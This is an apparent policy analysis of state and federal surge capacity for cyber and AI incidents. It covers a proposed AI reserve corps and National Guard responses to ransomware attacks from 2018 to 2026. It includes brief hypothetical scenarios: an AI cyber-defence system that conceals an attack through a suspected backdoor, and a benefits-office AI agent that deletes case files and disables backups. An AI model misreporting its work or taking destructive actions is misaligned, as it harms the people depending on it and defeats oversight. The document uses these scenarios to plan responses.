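State employees and volunteers may know a great deal about networks but very little about AI models. *Building AI surge capacity*, a November 2025 paper by three research organisations, the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Cambridge ERA, proposes a way to fill that gap. The paper is written for the federal government and focuses on national security crises, but much of its reasoning also applies to governors.

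The case for civilian responders starts with where AI experts work. The federal government has some at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the military's research agency DARPA, and the National Laboratories, but these teams are typically small and overextended. Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. Others work at universities and at nonprofits such as RAND, MITRE, and Redwood Research.

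The argument for civilian responders is that the government should leave experts in their normal jobs and bring them in when a crisis starts, rather than hire more of them permanently. On this view, permanent hiring would cost too much, and federal pay ceilings would probably make it impossible anyway. The technology also changes so quickly that the people still working on it have the most current knowledge.

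One of their scenarios shows why speed matters. Several regional grid operators use an AI system to detect cyberattacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the system keeps reporting no problems, and the operators suspect that a foreign government has planted a backdoor in it. Leaving the system running may help the attackers, but switching it off may remove a defence the operators depend on. They need someone who can examine the model within days.

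Existing hiring methods are much slower than that. The authors looked for the most promising ways to bring in outsiders and found three, each with a serious limit:

| Hiring route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the home employer can share the cost | For-profit companies, including AI developers, are not eligible |
| Expert or consultant appointment | The agency can hire from private companies | The expert may not do work that regular employees already do |
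| Schedule A appointment | The expert can do a wider range of work | There is no way to share the cost with the home employer |

Even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months.

The proposed solution is the national AI reserve corps. The government would select the specialists, check their backgrounds and grant their security clearances in advance. In a crisis, an agency would appoint them as special government employees, a category that federal law limits to 130 days of service in any 365. They would receive pay and job protection similar to a military reservist's, so an employer could not simply replace someone who had left for three weeks to examine a power company's AI system.

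The paper compares the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as possible homes for the corps, but does not choose among them. All four are civilian, so the corps would be quite different from a military reserve.

Security clearances are a large obstacle. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level, which gives access to sensitive intelligence, can take six months to more than a year. Clearing responders in advance would solve the timing problem, but only US citizens can obtain the clearances that many crises would require, which rules out a significant part of the talent. The government's standards on past drug use exclude or discourage others. The Institute for Law & AI suggests using temporary clearances more often, having agencies accept one another's clearances, and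 granting more waivers for past drug use when someone's skills are critical.

Company shares may be harder to deal with. Suppose an AI developer pays an engineer partly in stock, and the developer's model then fails inside a power company. The engineer may understand the model better than anyone in government, but the findings of an investigation could change the value of the engineer's shares. Federal conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent that kind of private gain. The engineer could sell the shares, but few people would do so for a few weeks of public service. Restrictions on former officials could then apply when the engineer returned to work.

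Employers may also object. In a serious AI crisis, the developer will want its best people working at the company. A reservist's right to return to a job afterwards doesn't give the employer much reason to support the deployment.

A quicker option, which the paper proposes, is to keep outside experts on retainer so that they start work as soon as an agency calls. This avoids some hiring rules, and a state could do the same without waiting for Congress. However, the paper says these contracts probably won't fill every gap.

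The federal government has since taken up the idea of a reserve in some form, with a June 2026 presidential memorandum calling for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president also asked national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Given those priorities, a county whose dispatch software had failed could not count on the reserve for help.

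For a governor, the main weakness of any federal reserve is that federal officials would decide where the specialists went, and they would naturally put national security first. An advocate for the Guard could add that its part-time soldiers already have much of what the proposal would create, including military pay, job protection and a training schedule. Many Guard cyber specialists also hold clearances for their federal missions.

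But none of this makes a soldier an expert on AI models. A Guard member who works for an AI developer and owns its stock also has the same conflict of interest as a civilian who does. And in a national crisis, the president could federalise the Guard's cyber units, which would leave the governor short of help.

A state could avoid the worst obstacles by building its own small reserve. Few state incidents would involve classified information. Someone investigating why an AI agent deleted a benefits office's files needs a background check and a confidentiality agreement, not a Top Secret clearance. Citizenship would also matter much less. The state would still need a rule for responders who own shares in AI developers. For example, it could let an employee of the developer explain how the model works but leave the findings on fault to someone else.

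### Combining civilians and the Guard

The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest, because California, Ohio and Virginia have not had to choose between civilian and Guard responders. In California, civilians lead the response and ask the Military Department for more people when they run short. Ohio has put civilian volunteers under the adjutant general. Virginia has civilians planning for AI-related attacks, and its legislature has voted to widen the governor's power to call the Guard.

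An AI incident would also involve several kinds of work. Suppose the benefits office's AI agent has deleted case files that twenty county offices rely on. The state's cyber centre could cut off the agent's access and call the developer. A Guard team could help the counties restore their records, much as it does after a ransomware attack. One or two AI specialists, perhaps working remotely under a retainer, could study the logs and advise whether the agent was safe to turn back on.

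There is a good argument for putting a civilian in charge of an AI incident response. The cyber centre's staff will be there before the soldiers arrive and after they leave, and they are more likely to know the AI developer. The Guard's advocates could accept civilian leadership without giving up much, since Guard teams already follow a mayor's priorities in ransomware cases.

The financial case for civilian responders is harder to agree on. California can afford a permanent centre with its own forensic laboratory, but a small state might struggle to pay for a handful of full-time responders. Its Guard already has a defensive cyber element, trained mostly at federal expense, so spending a little to prepare the Guard for AI incidents could be better value than starting a new agency. A larger state that already has an attack every few weeks would probably get more from hiring permanent staff.

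Whatever the mix, the state should avoid counting the same people twice. A security engineer could be a Guard member, a volunteer in the state's cyber corps and a federal AI reservist, and their employer could expect their help first. The state would then be planning on several responders but would get only one. The Institute for Law & AI warns that federal agencies without shared information could end up competing for the same experts in a crisis. States could have the same problem unless the Guard, the volunteer corps and the cyber centre compare their lists beforehand.

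## Guard responses to ransomware in Colorado, Louisiana and Texas

The Guard's reputation for handling cyber emergencies rests largely on its response to three ransomware attacks. In March 2018 Colorado's governor sent Guard specialists to help the state's transportation department. Louisiana and Texas deployed much larger Guard teams in the summer of 2019. All three states restored essential services, apparently without any victim paying a ransom. Civilians led the work each time, with the Guard's help, and the Guard had little part in some of the most important steps.

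### Colorado, 2018

The attack on the Colorado Department of Transportation began with a temporary server. An employee of the Governor's Office of Information Technology, which runs the technology of 17 state agencies, set it up in February 2018 to test a new process. The server had administrator privileges and connected directly to both the internet and the department's network. The employee skipped the standard security controls because the server would exist for only a couple of weeks. Attackers found it the same day and guessed the password after about 40,000 attempts, according to The Colorado Sun.

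The timeline below combines the newspaper's account with the official dates in *Colorado DOT Lessons Learned from 2018 Ransomware Attacks* (2022), the training company Cyberkraft's copy of the state's summary.

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 18 | The test server goes online and attackers find it |
| February 20 | The attackers get into the department's main network |
| February 21 | Ransomware called SamSam locks computers across the department |
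| February 28 | State staff finish restoring the system and go home |
| March 1 | The ransomware returns, and the governor declares an emergency |
| March 2 | About six Guard members arrive |
| March 3 | Three state agencies form a joint command group |
| March 6 to 8 | Responders contain the ransomware (accounts differ on the day) |
| March 9 | Responders finish removing the malware, and the Guard leaves |
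| About March 23 | The department has 80 percent of its systems back |

Forscey and Ruiz and the National Governors Association (2019) both put the damage at 150 servers and about 2,000 workstations. Kevin Klein, Colorado's director of homeland security and emergency management, later counted 339 servers, 1,274 laptops and 427 desktops, according to StateScoop's *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster*. Klein's count is probably the best because it is the most detailed. The attack also disabled the department's internet phones and the financial systems that paid its employees and contractors about $100 million a month. Traffic alerts and cameras ran separately and kept working.

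Deborah Blyth, the state's chief information security officer, never considered paying the ransom. The state had recently finished a backup programme, and the attackers could not reach those backups from the department's network. Her staff restored the system within a week. But they had searched only for SamSam, and other tools the attackers had left behind survived the restoration. On the morning of March 1, the staff found the ransomware running again.

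Blyth then called the state's Office of Emergency Management, mainly because an emergency declaration would give her access to the Guard. She explained in Government Technology's *Colorado Hack Offers Larger Lessons for Cybersafety* that she already knew what its specialists could do. Colorado's disaster law, reproduced in Justia's *2018 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2018), required the governor to declare an emergency if he found that a disaster had occurred or was imminent. Governor John Hickenlooper first declared the emergency verbally, which was enough for the Guard to mobilise within a day. The written declaration is the first entry in the Colorado State Publications Library's list of his 2018 executive orders, and most of the others concern wildfires.

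The Guard members who arrived on March 2 wore plain clothes so that they would not seem to be taking over. Blyth's account in SearchSecurity's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery* (2020) suggests that they came from Colorado's defensive cyber operations element, a type of small team that every state has. Lieutenant Colonel Brad Rhodes commanded both that element and a 39-person cyber protection team that Colorado shared with Utah, North Dakota and South Dakota, according to the National Guard Bureau. The six people sent were therefore a small part of his nominal force.

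Much of the Guard's work was organizing the response. State staff had been working 18-hour days, and Colonel Isaac Martinez, who led the Guard group, offered to take over so that they could sleep. He found that skilled people kept getting interrupted before they could finish a job. The Guard introduced two reporting meetings a day, at which Martinez always asked whether anyone had found new malware. The team listed its priorities on butcher paper on the wall.

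The Guard also did technical work. The ransomware had locked the machines that held the department's network diagrams, so responders had to redraw the diagrams from memory. Rhodes says in NGAUS's *Strong Byte* that his team helped with this and with containing the ransomware and wiping it from the network. "We weren't in charge, but we were helping guide them," he says.

The organisation chart supports him. *Lessons in Resiliency*, a set of slides by Willis, the director of the emergency management office, shows Guard members on two of the three technical teams, one for malware and one for the network. State staff and private vendors worked on all three teams, including the third, which handled laptops and other individual machines and had no Guard members. All three teams reported to Blyth and her incident response staff. Above them was the joint command group, made up of the transportation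 department, the technology office and the state's homeland security and emergency management division.

Michael Willis, the director who made the slides, ran the daily meetings and made sure people did what they had promised. He was a civilian official, though he had also served in the National Guard. His office kept track of who was in the building, ordered the right number of meals and brought in pallets of bottled water. Blyth has said the water helped people think more clearly. She wished she had called a week sooner, referring more to the emergency management office than to the Guard.

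At the peak, about 130 people a day worked on Colorado's response, including staff from four security vendors, an incident response firm, the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA and the FBI, which collected evidence throughout. The governor's emergency declaration allowed Colorado to request workers from other states, who reinstalled software on the many damaged machines and gave the state's own staff some rest.

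Responders contained the ransomware within a week of the six Guard members' arrival, but so much else changed in the same few days that nobody can isolate the Guard's effect. One change was the use of software that spots suspicious behaviour on a computer. The state had bought it before the attack and had scheduled its installation at the transportation department for the week after the ransomware struck. Responders tested it on infected machines in a separate network, where it caught and isolated the malware. That gave them the confidence to switch the department's computers back on.

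The best-known result of the call-up is that 80 percent of systems had been restored about three weeks after the declaration. This is even weaker evidence of what the Guard achieved, because its members had gone home two weeks earlier. They helped to stop the attack and clean the network, and others finished the restoration.

Blyth put the cost of the response at $1.7 million for overtime, meals and equipment, and Klein put it at about $1.5 million. Neither figure includes a separate amount for the Guard. While the clean-up was still under way, Blyth persuaded the legislature to add $11.9 million to her security budget, about seven times what the response cost.

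The state's after-action report, which Blyth's office wrote with the emergency managers, is fairly critical of the state's preparation. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups* (2019), the technology office used its cyber response plan but had not rehearsed it often enough to use it confidently, so it had no systematic way to respond as the incident got worse. Staff turnover had also left the office short of firewall specialists, and it had to ask other agencies for volunteers, who were less knowledgeable.

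Even the transportation department's business continuity plan nearly caused a second outbreak. It told staff to take their laptops to the public health department's headquarters, where an infected machine could have exposed that agency's network. Two people set off before colleagues stopped them. Willis's list of things to do differently starts with setting up the joint command sooner and also includes giving each group, vendors among them, a clear job earlier.

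### Louisiana, 2019

Louisiana had a cyber annex to its emergency plan before its first big attack. State emergency plans divide the work into numbered support functions, each with its own lead agencies. Governor John Bel Edwards formally established Emergency Support Function 17, for cyber incidents, through executive order JBE 19-12.

A briefing by the Louisiana Department of Health (2021) lists four key agencies in the annex: the Governor's Office of Homeland Security and Emergency Preparedness, the State Police, the National Guard and the Office of Technology Services (the state's IT department). They can call on private companies and volunteers as well as state employees. The annex covers significant incidents at state bodies and disruptions to critical infrastructure, including threats that have not yet caused damage. The State Police's intelligence centre analyses the threat and liaises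 with other law enforcement agencies.

According to a presentation for the Louisiana Board of Regents (2022), a victim in Louisiana first files a request through the governor's emergency office, then signs an agreement that sets the scope of the work, limits what each side may disclose and protects the responders from liability. The victim must also provide desks, access badges, an internet connection and enough air conditioning. Minnesota's order for St. Paul had no such terms. Louisiana helps victims on a first-come, first-served basis, so a signed agreement does not guarantee that responders will be available.

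The 2019 emergency built up over about two weeks. The school system in Monroe, in northern Louisiana, noticed a disruption on July 8. StateScoop's *Louisiana declares emergency over cyberattacks targeting schools* reported that Sabine Parish schools lost their phones and other systems on July 21. Edwards declared a statewide emergency on July 24. The Louisiana Governor's Office listed school systems in Sabine, Morehouse and Ouachita parishes as victims at that point. Attacks on schools in East Carroll and Tangipahoa parishes soon followed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lessons from Louisiana's recent response to ransomware attacks* (2019).

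Counts of the affected Louisiana school districts range from three to twelve, mostly because people counted at different times or counted different things. Dickie Howze, the state's chief information officer, gave the clearest explanation in Government Technology's *How Louisiana Responded to Its Recent Ransomware Attacks*. The attackers targeted twelve districts. They locked the files of five, and responders removed the ransomware from the other seven before it could lock theirs. KATC's *State office releases details of summer school system hacking* reports that the governor's emergency office later published the same split. The state's later figure is better than the National Guard Bureau's August count of 11 districts.

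Saving the seven districts was probably the best result in any of the three states, and civilians seem to deserve most of the credit. After the State Police confirmed that the malware was ransomware, the state's chief information security officer, Dustin Glover, wrote a six-phase list of containment steps in a little over 24 hours. The first instruction was to unplug the computer. This kind of ransomware spreads unnoticed through a network before it locks anything, so a district that acted quickly could still save its files. Howze credits this procedure with saving the seven districts.

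The Guard supplied many of the people who went to the districts. General Lengyel of the National Guard Bureau said there were about 70 of them in StateScoop's *Ransomware threat raises National Guard’s role in state cybersecurity*. The emergency office coordinated the response, and the Office of Technology Services led the technical work. The FBI and Microsoft also helped.

Major Alan Dunn, who commanded the Louisiana Guard's cyber protection unit, described one of these deployments in StateScoop's *‘User education’ key to prevent ransomware, says state cyber commander*. He took about a dozen Army and Air Guard members to a district whose administrators were overwhelmed. In such places, he said, running the computers may be someone's second job, and there may be no accurate map of the network. His team had to work out what the district owned during the response. The team rebuilt the network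 and restored vital services within 10 days.

The district's cybersecurity insurance brought in the private security firm Kroll to investigate the attack and recover any student data the attackers might have compromised, which left Dunn's team of soldiers free to rebuild. A district without insurance would have needed someone else to do Kroll's work.

Lengyel credited the Guard with limiting the damage quickly enough for schools to open on time. That is plausible for Dunn's district, where a dozen extra people could rebuild a network that the local staff could not. But Glover's list suggests that it gives the Guard too much credit for the response as a whole. Louisiana was also still recovering in September, after schools had opened.

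That November, the Office of Technology Services took many state servers offline in response to a ransomware attack. The office led the recovery, and the Guard took part. Edwards compared the attack to the one on the schools, according to SearchSecurity, and a security specialist told the site that state offices seemed to have closed only for the morning. A December attack on New Orleans was Louisiana's third cyber emergency in about six months.

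Colonel Stephen Durel, the Louisiana Guard's deputy chief of cyber operations, said in Route Fifty's *How hurricane response helped one state’s cyber preparedness* (2024) that many parishes already knew and trusted the Guard from hurricanes. Once Guard members had established a relationship, other state responders could start helping too. A new agency would struggle to match that advantage. But Durel also said turnover was a problem, because some members gain a few years' experience and then move away, often to another state's Guard, which makes their local contacts less useful to Louisiana.

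### Texas, 2019

The Texas attack hit more places at once, 23 local governments in all, most of them small. Before dawn on August 16, 2019, hackers broke into TSM Consulting Services, a company that managed technology for local governments, and used its remote-access software to take over some of its customers' networks. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack*, an Associated Press story based partly on thousands of pages of documents, describes what followed in several of the towns.

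In Borger, a city of fewer than 13,000 people, printers produced ransom demands and staff could no longer open their files. Residents couldn't pay water bills or get birth certificates. In Graham, the ransomware reached a police server, and the city lost hundreds of body-camera videos.

Texas responded quickly, according to the times its chief information officer, Todd Kimbriel, gave in StateScoop's *How Texas used its disaster playbook after a huge ransomware attack*. By 8:46 a.m. the Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology department, knew that ransomware had hit several local governments. By noon the State Operations Center in Austin, which normally handles hurricanes and floods, was coordinating the response.

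Kimbriel gave much of the credit to a 2017 law that allowed the governor to declare a disaster for a cyberattack. The operations centre needs a disaster declaration before it can send help. He said that without the law, the state would have found it much harder to assist so many small towns.

In one small North Texas city, the ransomware locked the screens that workers used to control the water supply, and they had to run it by hand. The water stayed safe to drink. When the state's technology department learned that the attack had reached a water utility, it asked the governor's office for a disaster declaration, and Governor Greg Abbott issued one. The process also required a formal request for state assistance, the same kind that brings help to local governments after a storm.

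Texas also had a written cyber response plan, which the team of Nancy Rainosek, the state's chief information security officer, had prepared several years earlier. Kimbriel said officials simply followed it.

Officials had a plan, but they did not know which towns needed help because the hackers had locked TSM's list of clients. State staff had to telephone local governments to find out. One insisted that it was fine, then admitted days later that it wasn't. By the afternoon of August 20, responders had reached all 22 victims confirmed by then, and more than a quarter of those victims had moved on to repair and recovery. These figures come from the department's update, which Dissent (2019) reproduced in *Texas DIR issues update on coordinated ransomware attack on multiple government agencies*. The final count of victims was 23.

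The technology department led the response. The same update lists more than a dozen supporting organizations, including the Texas Division of Emergency Management, a response team from the Texas A&M University System, the state's environmental and utility regulators, and federal agencies. The Guard came under the Texas Military Department. The emergency managers provided a secure chat application, software for tracking tasks and, Rainosek recalled, plenty of food.

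The National Guard Bureau's statement of August 22 put the Guard's contribution at nearly 40 people, while Lengyel told reporters it was roughly 50. Either figure is about two people per victim, so the state had to decide where to send them first. Major General Norris of the Texas Guard told Cronk (2019), in *National Guard disrupts cyberattacks across US*, that a joint team of soldiers and airmen assessed the damage and the Guard then assigned people based on what the team found.

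Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy Sereno, a senior cybersecurity officer in the Texas Military Department, was at his civilian job at Dell when the state called on him. He helped send Guard members to the affected cities, where they assessed the damage, restored data from backups and regained control of locked systems.

In Jackson County that May, the Texas Guard had left the county's own technicians to finish the recovery. Its teams normally restore a victim's systems to about 25 percent before handing over, C4ISRNET reports. With 23 victims and about 40 people, this low threshold makes sense because the team can move on to the next town sooner, but it works only if the town has someone who can finish the recovery.

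Sources differ on how long the recovery took. In Route Fifty's *Ransomware routed by fast-acting, info-sharing Texans*, Rainosek said all 23 local governments were operational within eight days. C4ISRNET reported about two weeks, but its article also wrongly places the attack in June and calls the victims counties. Cronk's article for the Guard has the same two mistakes, and both articles draw on remarks by Norris. Rainosek's figure is more reliable because her department led the response.

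Many of the communities, though operational, were still rebuilding or replacing damaged systems when Kimbriel and Rainosek spoke publicly about the attack some weeks later. The state left monitoring software on the computers for 30 days in case malware remained. Nearly two years after the attack, Borger officials were still finding that old reports and address records were gone.

The attackers demanded $2.5 million in total, and none of the victims paid. Rainosek said that finding a solution had cost less than the ransom would have.

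### What the three cases share

The table compares the main features of the three responses. For Louisiana, it covers only the July attack on the schools.

| | Colorado, 2018 | Louisiana, July 2019 | Texas, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | One state department | 12 school districts, 5 of them with locked files | 23 local governments |
| Technical lead | Governor's Office of Information Technology | Office of Technology Services | Department of Information Resources |
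| Guard members | About 6 | About 70 | About 40 to 50 |
| Main Guard work | Relieving tired staff, organising the response, removing malware | Rebuilding school networks | Assessing damage, restoring backups, regaining locked systems |
| Recovery | 80 percent of systems in about a month | Vital services in one district within 10 days | All victims operational within eight days |

In all three states, the governor's emergency declaration allowed the Guard to respond. The officials' accounts don't give the members' duty status, but they were probably on state active duty, since a governor called them up under a state declaration. In Colorado, the Guard arrived the day after the declaration, but the technology office had first spent eight days trying to manage with its own staff and vendors. Texas took only a few hours to decide on a declaration, partly because the danger to a water supply was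 so obvious.

The legal basis for these responses differed. Colorado's governor used a general disaster law, while Texas had changed its law to cover cyberattacks, a change Kimbriel described as essential. Like Minnesota's order for St. Paul, a disaster law that covers only cyberattacks would not cover an incident without an attacker.

Each state also had a written plan, though the plans were not equally useful. Louisiana's annex had already assigned agencies to the work, and Texas followed its plan from the first morning. Colorado had barely practised its plan, and the emergency managers had to build a command structure during the crisis. This probably explains part of the difference in speed, but Texas and Louisiana also had Colorado's experience to learn from, and the attacks were different.

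Colorado seems to have benefited more from joint training than from its plan. Exercises before the attack had included the technology office, the Guard and the emergency managers. Rhodes said that when his team walked in, "we knew everybody".

Civilians led the technical work in every case. Louisiana comes closest to an exception, because the Board of Regents presentation names the Guard and the Office of Technology Services as joint leaders of the cyber annex, but the technology office led the work in both July and November. The Guard still influenced the response. In Colorado, Martinez's meetings changed how civilians worked, even though he had no authority over them.

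The Guard mostly triaged, cleaned and rebuilt systems. Lengyel also listed finding the source of an attack among its goals, but officials describe others doing most of the investigation. The FBI gathered evidence in Colorado, and the State Police and Kroll did the forensic work in Louisiana. In Texas, someone had unplugged a computer from the internet but left it running, which preserved its memory and helped investigators learn who was responsible.

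Rebuilding also depended on what the victims had done beforehand. Colorado could refuse to pay because its backups were out of the attackers' reach. Borger had paid for off-site backups and restored most city services within days, but its police department had kept its data locally and lost access to earlier incident reports. A Guard team can reinstall servers but can restore files only from saved copies, so even a large team might have little to restore at the benefits office whose AI agent switched off the backups.

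## Evidence since 2020 on whether Guard help works

Victims of cyberattacks have kept asking for the Guard since 2020, and officials usually praise it afterwards. It is much harder to tell how much sooner a city recovers with the Guard's help, because Guard members work alongside city staff, private security firms and federal investigators, and most of the people who write about the response took part in it. The best evidence comes from St. Paul, Minnesota, which published a day-by-day account of its 2025 attack.

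### Counting the call-ups

The best-known count of Guard cyber missions is Clarke's 2021 paper for the think tank Third Way, *How Often Does the National Guard Respond to Cyberattacks?* Clarke found that governors had activated the Guard for cyber support at least 41 times since 2018. Of these activations, 23 were for ransomware, 17 were for election security, and one was for both. Eight of the ransomware activations helped local governments and seven helped public school systems. Activations peaked in 2020, mainly because states wanted help protecting that year's elections.

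North Carolina called on the Guard most often, eight times to Louisiana's four. Seven of the eight activations were for ransomware, according to StateScoop's *States called National Guard for cyber help at least 41 times*. In May 2020, the Guard responded to an attack that disrupted phones, email and internet service in Person County and the city of Roxboro. Maria Thompson, then the state's top cybersecurity official, said her office was making more use of military cyber units alongside civilians. North Carolina's high total may therefore reflect how readily it calls the Guard as much as an unusual number of attacks.

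Clarke relied on public information, so the count misses unannounced activations. It also covers only 24 of the 27 states that had activated the Guard. Clarke counted each activation once, whether the governor sent six people or seventy, and did not record how the victims fared.

No newer national count of missions appears to exist. The Guard activated more than 400 cyber specialists in 2025, according to Nordhaus, but that figure doesn't show how many missions they served on. Four hundred people would be enough for about a dozen missions the size of St. Paul's or more than sixty the size of Colorado's in 2018.

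The count depends just as much on how a mission is defined. An official quoted in Reserve & National Guard Magazine said California's military cyber experts had taken part in more than 386 incident response missions in one year. That is about nine times Third Way's total for the whole country over more than three years. California had nearly 50 full-time members on state active duty working with civilian agencies, and it presumably counts much of their routine help as missions.

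### St. Paul, 2025

On July 25, 2025, security software flagged unusual activity on a backup server at St. Paul's regional water service. The city hired Moxfive, a private incident response firm, the next day. On July 28, the attackers tried to encrypt the city's virtual servers, and officials shut down the whole network. On July 29, Mayor Melvin Carter declared an emergency and Governor Walz ordered the Guard to assist. These dates come from the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), a set of documents for a legislative hearing.

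Lieutenant Colonel Brian Morgan, who coordinates the Minnesota Guard's cyber work, says in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025) that the team was in the city within "a few hours" of the request. The city had warned the Guard a day or two earlier that it might need help. Thirteen members were in St. Paul by July 30, nine more arrived on August 4, and 34 in total served there during the 17 days.

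Preparation explains much of that speed. Morgan had already worked out who would go and had the phone numbers of the federal and state officials who came, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). The city's chief information security officer, Stefanie Horvath, was also an assistant adjutant general in the Minnesota Guard, though she worked on this attack as a civilian. Few cities have a connection like that, and it means that one of the city officials best placed to judge the Guard's work was also a senior Guard officer.

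The city's documents make it possible to see which parts of the recovery the Guard worked on.

| Step | When | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the intrusion | July 25 | The city |
| Investigating the attack | From July 26 | Moxfive, with the FBI leading the criminal investigation |
| Shutting down the network | July 28 | The city |
| Restoring dispatch software in police and fire vehicles | From August 1 | State and county agencies with the Guard |
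| Installing security software on city devices | From August 1 | City staff and the Guard, with guidance from Moxfive |
| Resetting employees' passwords and scanning their devices | August 10 to 13 | City staff and the Guard |
| Restoring the remaining systems | After August 14 | City staff and contractors |

The Guard's most valuable contribution was probably its work on the devices. The city would not fully restore its services until 95 percent of its devices had gone through the security process, so faster work on them could speed up the whole recovery. By August 6 the installation was 81 percent complete. The city then called its employees to an auditorium to reset their passwords and have their devices scanned. Nearly 1,000 came on the first day and more than 3,000 in all. This work needs many careful people for a short time, which surge capacity can provide. Jaime Wascalus, the city's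 chief information officer, told a conference that her team was amazing but "we don't have enough of them".

Carter went further in a letter thanking the adjutant general, writing that the Guard's support had kept emergency services and payroll running without interruption. That gives the Guard too much credit for emergency services, which had kept running for four days before the soldiers arrived. The Guard did help restore dispatch information to vehicles, and one major stopped on his way home from a 16-hour day to fix a police officer's squad car computer. But the city could also rebuild from clean July 25 backups, which it had kept disconnected from its network.

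The recovery lasted much longer than the Guard's stay. As of October 22, almost three months after the attack began and ten weeks after the Guard left, the city had restored 75 percent of its systems. That figure is an imperfect measure of success, because officials used the attack to retire old applications that departments had been reluctant to replace. The remaining 25 percent may therefore include systems the city chose not to restore.

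The city had $2.5 million in unplanned recovery costs, including more than $2 million for services, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026), a summary of local news reports. Walz approved $1.2 million in state disaster aid. His order charged the Guard's costs to the state, so the city's total probably excludes them. Without a figure for the Guard's costs, nobody can say whether its help was cheaper than hiring another 34 people from a security firm.

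St. Paul refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers published about 43 gigabytes of stolen data. The City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 12,484. It credits the outside security firm and cooperation with law enforcement but does not mention the Guard. This omission is at most a weak criticism of the Guard, because state law required the report to cover the data breach, and the Guard had mainly worked on getting the city running again. A broader after-action report was still unfinished in March 2026.

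### Maryland and Nebraska

In Maryland's task force, Guard members already work beside state IT staff, so it should be a good test of whether a standing arrangement works better than an emergency call-up. Some of the Guard members search networks for intruders, and some test defences by trying to break in.

The attack on Maryland's state government in the autumn of 2025 could have provided that test, but few details have been published. Peck reports that the airmen spent two weeks there, advising on recovery and helping to strengthen defences against future attacks. The article, published by the National Guard Bureau, describes the disruption as temporary but does not give the team's size, the cost or the recovery time. It quotes only Guard commanders about the response. An account from the IT department would be more useful, because its staff could explain what they would have done without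 the airmen.

The fact sheet from NGAUS, a lobby group, lists threat hunters, attack analysts, engineers and penetration testers as part of the autumn response. Peck's article uses that list to describe the Guard members on the standing task force, and nobody in it says that all of those specialists worked on the attack. A reader of the fact sheet could easily imagine a larger operation than the one Peck describes.

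The task force's preventive work might provide better evidence of its value. In August 2025, Maryland Guard soldiers joined local water utilities, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency in a three-day workshop that included a simulated attack on water systems. The participants found gaps in their networks and communications. If utilities have since closed those gaps, the Guard may have done more good through the workshop than in the autumn response, but a utility that avoids an attack has no recovery time to compare.

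Nebraska's call-up for North Platte and Lincoln County in October 2026 is even harder to judge. The phone failure was only partial. The public safety building kept its phones, and the transit service moved its main number to a cellphone, according to Topping. Governor Pillen said on the first day, before the Guard team could have achieved much, that it had "the knowledge and specialized training" for such situations. Topping's article appeared a day later and gives no team size, cost or result, so the case provides no evidence yet of what the Guard accomplished.

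### Nevada's recovery

Nevada handled a larger attack in 2025, relying mostly on private firms for outside help. In May, a state employee downloaded a tool that looked legitimate but contained malware. The attackers spent more than three months in the state's systems, deleted backup information, and launched ransomware on August 24. The attack caused some disruption at more than 60 agencies. The state closed its offices, and residents couldn't get driver's licences.

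Nevada finished restoring its services in about 28 days. The Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026) attributes the speed partly to contracts it had negotiated before the attack and to cyber insurance, which let specialists start within hours. The state's chief information officer, Timothy Galluzi, gave the same explanation in the Nevada Commission on Homeland Security's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). He also credited his staff with isolating the ransomware before it spread beyond one group of virtual machines. The FBI and CISA also helped.

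Neither state document mentions the Guard in the response. It may have had a small part, but it was clearly not the main source of extra people. The Nevada National Guard (2023) had presented a plan for its own cyber task force more than two years before the attack, so its lack of a larger role was not because it had ignored cyberattacks.

| | St. Paul | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | One city government | More than 60 state agencies |
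| Extra help | 34 Guard members, a private firm, state and federal agencies | Private firms and federal agencies |
| How soon extra help started | Private firm hired within a day; Guard in the city within hours of its request | Private firms at work within hours |
| State of the backups | Clean copies kept off the network | Attackers deleted or damaged backups |
| Recovery | 75 percent of systems after almost three months | Services restored in about 28 days |
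| Reported cost | $2.5 million | At least $1.5 million |
| Ransom paid | No | No |

On these figures, Nevada, which did not use soldiers, recovered faster and spent less than St. Paul. This does not show that the Guard slowed St. Paul down, because the attack in Nevada stayed within one part of its network, while St. Paul shut down everything and then checked thousands of devices. The two governments may also have counted different things as restored. The costs are hard to compare too. AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* gives $1.5 million as Nevada's minimum cost and reports that insurance paid it, whereas St. Paul's total includes overtime and new equipment.

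Nevada's case does show that a government can recover from a serious attack without relying on soldiers if it has arranged other help in advance. The private firms there started about as quickly as the Guard did in St. Paul. Hiring firms suits a state that already has good insurance and contracts. A small county with neither could spend the first days of an attack looking for a firm and the money to pay it, so the Guard would help more there.

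Afterwards, Nevada's legislature chose to build a civilian reserve. A new law lets Galluzi take command of IT and security staff from across the executive branch if the governor declares a cybersecurity emergency. He told the commission in February 2026 that the state was moving towards practising this. The staff would already know the state's systems, but each agency would lose its own specialists while an attack might be spreading.

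### Separating the Guard's effect from everyone else's

Governors tend to call the Guard when an attack exceeds what the victim and its contractors can handle, so the Guard's cases are likely to be harder than average. This is a problem for the comparison with Nevada and almost any other like it, because comparing recovery times alone would make the Guard look worse than it is.

Publicity, by contrast, makes Guard help look more effective. A governor who sends soldiers usually announces it, and the Guard's lobby group picks successful missions for its fact sheets. Mayors have good reason to thank the people who helped them, whether or not the help made a large difference. Officials who write after-action reports are also reviewing their own decisions. Nevada's technology office, for example, praised contracts it had signed.

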